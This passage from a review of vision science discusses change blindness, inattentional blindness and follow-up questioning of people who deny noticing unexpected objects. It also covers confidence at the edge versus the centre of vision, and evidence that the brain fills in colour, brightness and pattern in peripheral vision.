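These results resemble change blindness, the failure to notice a large change in a scene. In experiments that Beatson and colleagues describe, people memorised pictures of natural scenes and watched for changes. The experimenters deleted or rotated an object while a person's eyes were jumping from one place to another, when vision is strongly suppressed. People often missed large changes. They noticed more changes when the object was close to where they were looking, or when their eyes were already moving towards it.

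Noticing a change in a scene takes memory and comparison. Failures to notice changes are good evidence that people don't carry a detailed picture of the whole scene from one look to the next, but they don't show how much people experience during each look. In *Demystifying visual awareness*, Rosenholtz argues that many of the tasks in this field are inherently difficult, so people may fail because the decision is too complex and not because they see too little. People may also miss only some kinds of change. Kim and Chong cite an experiment in which people looking at several faces at once noticed when the faces lost coarse detail but not when they lost fine detail.

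Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected in plain view while attending to something else. Unlike change blindness, it needn't involve a failure to compare two views. In the best-known experiment, published by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris in 1999, people watched a video and counted how often the players in white shirts passed a basketball. A woman in a gorilla suit walked through the game for five seconds, and about half the viewers did not report her. A longer appearance might not have helped much. Wood and Simons (2019) found in *Now or never* that people who noticed an unexpected object did so soon after it appeared. Doubling or tripling its time in view barely changed how many people noticed it.

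Many researchers conclude that people who miss the gorilla don't see it at all, usually because those people answer "no" when asked whether they noticed anything unusual. But a person with only a vague impression may also say "no" to be safe. In choice blindness experiments, too, some people notice a swap and don't mention it. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker and colleagues therefore asked follow-up questions in five online experiments with more than 25,000 people in total.

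In one experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared at one side of the display for a fifth of a second. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers told these people there had been a line and asked which side it was on. 64% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In other experiments, an unexpected shape moved across the screen for five seconds while people counted how often moving squares bounced off the walls.

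| Unexpected object | Question | Correct answers from people who denied noticing it |
|---|---|---|
| Red line, 0.2 seconds | Which side? | 64% |
| Red or blue line, 0.2 seconds | Which colour? | 59% |
| Moving shape, 5 seconds | Which shape? | about 55% |
| Moving shape, 5 seconds | Which colour? | about 52% |
| Moving shape, 5 seconds | Which side? | about 51%, no better than chance |

(The figures for the moving shape are approximate conversions from sensitivity scores in the largest experiment, in which 2,339 people denied noticing it.)

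These are group averages, and different mixes of individuals could produce them. Everyone who missed the red line may have had a slight idea of where it was, or 27% may have known and the rest guessed, with half of the guessers right by luck. For the moving shape, only about 9% would need to have known its shape and 5% its colour, so most of the people who denied noticing it could have missed it completely.

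Nartker and colleagues also put the usual question to people whose screens showed no extra object. In the largest experiment, 7% of them said they had noticed something, while 29% of the people whose screens did show an extra object said they hadn't. In signal detection terms, people set a high criterion for saying "yes".

The researchers think that people who denied noticing the objects probably had some weak awareness of them, although they call this claim tentative and secondary to their main finding. They argue that people made deliberate judgments about what an object looked like, which is normally a sign of having seen it. Kim and Chong also interpret the results as partial awareness. Alternatively, the information may have improved people's guesses without their experiencing anything, as many researchers believe happens in blindsight. The high criterion is consistent with both explanations,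 because evidence just short of a criterion will improve a guess whether or not the person experiences it.

People's confidence might help distinguish faint awareness from unconscious processing, since someone who faintly saw a line should have some doubt about saying "no". In another of the experiments, 204 people were highly confident that they had noticed nothing, yet they did better than chance at saying where the line had been, scoring the equivalent of about 60% correct. That fits unconscious processing better than faint awareness, though some of them may have seen the line, forgotten it, and remembered something when they heard the question. Oddly, the 601 people who were only moderately confident did not do detectably better than chance, so neither group's result is strong evidence. The experiments show that people who say "no" can still have some information about the line, but they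 give much weaker support to the claim that these people were aware of something.

The same objection applies to how Cohen and colleagues questioned people about the vanished colour. Nartker and colleagues point out that people who have said "no" once may be reluctant to contradict themselves when asked a more pointed question. A better test would have made everyone choose between "the edges were coloured" and "the edges were grey", and included some people whose scene had stayed in colour.

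Even with better questions, the tests using the vanished colour, the altered scenes and the gorilla couldn't show whether experience is sparse, inflated or filled in, because all three views allow that people miss things.

### Confidence in the centre and at the edge

Measuring confidence gives a better test of inflation. If inflation occurs, people should be overconfident about what they see at the edge of vision when they are as accurate there as at the center, at least for things they aren't attending to.

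In 2018, Brian Odegaard and colleagues reported evidence of overconfidence from an experiment on crowding, which Beatson and colleagues describe. People judged the tilt of a striped patch at the edge of vision and rated their confidence. The patch appeared either alone or between two others, an arrangement meant to imitate the clutter of ordinary scenes. With neighbours present, people's confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they were more confident in their wrong answers than when the patch appeared alone.

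In *Deflating inflation*, Abid suggests that people were overconfident because they know that outside the laboratory they can look straight at a crowded object. This is close to the easy-access view. Knotts and colleagues reply that people could look straight at an uncrowded object too, so this knowledge doesn't explain the difference between the two conditions.

A more serious problem is that people were less accurate with crowded patches. Misleading evidence is more often strong in a harder task, so someone who applied the same standard of confidence throughout would be more confident in their mistakes about crowded patches. This would not show that crowding makes people overconfident when accuracy is equal. A study that equalised accuracy found no overconfidence about crowded patches. Odegaard's experiment also had no patches in the centre of vision for comparison.

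Toscani and colleagues made that comparison in *Underconfidence in peripheral vision*. Fifteen students saw two striped patches one after the other, one where they were looking and one 30 degrees to the right. They judged the tilt of each and then said which judgment was more likely to be correct. The researchers varied the contrast of the patches to estimate each person's accuracy at every level. When the two judgments were equally accurate, people trusted the central one more. They trusted both equally only when the peripheral judgment was much more accurate, for example 98% correct against 50% for the central one.

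Participants might have relied on how the patches looked, since those at the edge needed higher contrast. In a further experiment, the researchers made the central patches tiny and the peripheral ones large, so that the central ones needed higher contrast, and participants still trusted the centre more.

Sharvashidze, Toscani and Valsecchi (2025) found the opposite bias in *Peripheral overconfidence in a scene categorization task*. Twelve people saw pairs of photographs, each for a twentieth of a second, and said whether each showed a desert, beach, mountain or forest. They saw only the middle of one photograph in each pair and only the surrounding part of the other. When their accuracy was equal, they were more confident about the photograph with the middle missing.

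Sharvashidze and colleagues suggest that people know from experience that the edge of vision is good for taking in a whole scene but not for picking out fine detail. If so, their confidence rests partly on an assumption about their own eyesight, and it is misplaced when an experimenter makes the two judgments equally accurate. But the surrounding part also showed more of the picture, which could have made people feel surer. It reached only about 11 degrees from the centre, compared with 30 degrees in the experiment with striped patches, so the two experiments differed in more than the task.

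These results count against a general tendency to overrate the edge of vision. They fit especially poorly with the idea that inflation explains why the edge seems finely detailed, because people trusted the edge less on the task that required fine detail. Defenders of inflation can reply that the participants were attending to both patches, whereas people normally ignore most of what is at the edge. Some evidence supports this reply. In a driving simulation that Toscani and colleagues mention, people looking for particular colours in pedestrians' clothing said "yes" more readily for places they weren't attending to.

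In preliminary findings from 2025, Beatson and colleagues report both tendencies. People were too ready to say that something was present at the unattended edge, but at equal accuracy their confidence fell with distance from the centre. Inflation may therefore affect whether people think something is there more than how well they think they can see it. *An embarrassment of richnesses* points out that someone who wrongly reports stripes on a plain background may be experiencing stripes. Inflation would then change the content of experience without making it sparse.

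### Colours and patterns that the brain supplies

If filling-in makes a grey banana look slightly yellow, people who adjust its colour until it looks grey will go too far and make it slightly blue. Beatson and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Metzger, Valsecchi and Toscani had people adjust objects this way, either in the centre of vision or 10 degrees from it. When the object was off to the side, people moved its colour further from its typical colour, and their settings varied more, a sign that the signal was less reliable.

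Filling-in predicts that people will turn a banana blue to make it look grey, but easy access and inflation do not. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation, because knowing that bananas are yellow gives people no reason to think that a bluish one is grey. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how things look than the confidence ratings are.

The brain also seems to extend what is in the centre of vision outwards. In the uniformity illusion, people stare at the middle of a display whose edges differ in, for example, colour or pattern size. After several seconds, the edges often seem to change to match the middle. In 2026 Otten and colleagues tested whether people had just stopped attending to the edges. They waited until people reported the illusion, then changed the middle to match the actual edges. The whole display was now uniform, and people who had only ignored the edges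 should have seen it that way. But many still saw the edges in the illusory colour or size, and their attempts to reproduce what was there were biased in the same direction.

A test with tilt gave a different result. After someone stares at tilted lines for a while, other lines seem to tilt the opposite way. When people had the uniformity illusion with tilted patches, this after-effect matched the real tilt at the edges, not the tilt they had reported seeing. Early visual areas apparently kept responding to the real pattern, and the illusion arose at some later stage. Experience may depend on these later stages. If so, the edges really did look uniform, and people described their experience correctly even though the early signal had not changed.

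The brain seems to extend brightness from the centre of vision outwards only within a single object. Without some limit, looking at a red cup would tint the books beside it. In an experiment on brightness, people looked at either a bright or a dark part of an object while matching the brightness of another part off to the side. The part off to the side seemed darker when they were looking at a dark area. The effect disappeared when they looked at an equally dark or bright place outside the object.

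For other objects it may rely on what it has learned. Valsecchi and Gegenfurtner showed people a disc at the edge of vision and changed its size by 10% while their eyes were moving towards it. They didn't notice the changes, but within a single session, discs at the edge began to look larger or smaller, in line with the change. They had evidently learned how a disc at the edge would look once they turned to it.

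People can also trust filled-in content more than a real signal. In very dim light, the centre of the eye is blind because it lacks the receptors that work in the dark, and the brain fills the gap using what surrounds it. Gloriani and Schütz let people in the dark choose which of two striped patterns to judge. The participants preferred the one nearer the centre, even though its part in the gap was filled in and the other pattern was fully visible. We would expect this if people can't tell from the experience itself which parts are filled in. It also fits the finding that people trust central vision more than peripheral vision.

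Filling-in therefore has better support than inflation as an explanation of how things at the edge of vision look, but only for things people are attending to. In the experiments on colour, brightness and size, people had to attend to something at the edge in order to judge it, and the changes were fairly modest. The uniformity illusion is more dramatic, but it usually takes several seconds of steady staring, whereas people looking around normally move their eyes three or four times a second. A newer version, with no border between the middle and the edges, worked after one second. Beatson and colleagues also trained a neural network to restore colour to the outer parts of photographs, with plausible results. This suggests that ordinary scenes are regular enough for a brain to do the same, but it doesn't show that brains actually do so.

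Researchers could test what happens where people aren't attending by repeating the experiment with the vanishing colour, blanking the screen while the edges were grey, and asking people to match the colour of something that had been there, such as a tree. If people who had noticed nothing chose grey, they would have taken in the change without realising it. If they chose green, they might have been seeing green or only assuming the tree was green because trees usually are. Cohen and colleagues raise this problem and think it is extremely difficult to distinguish these two possibilities.
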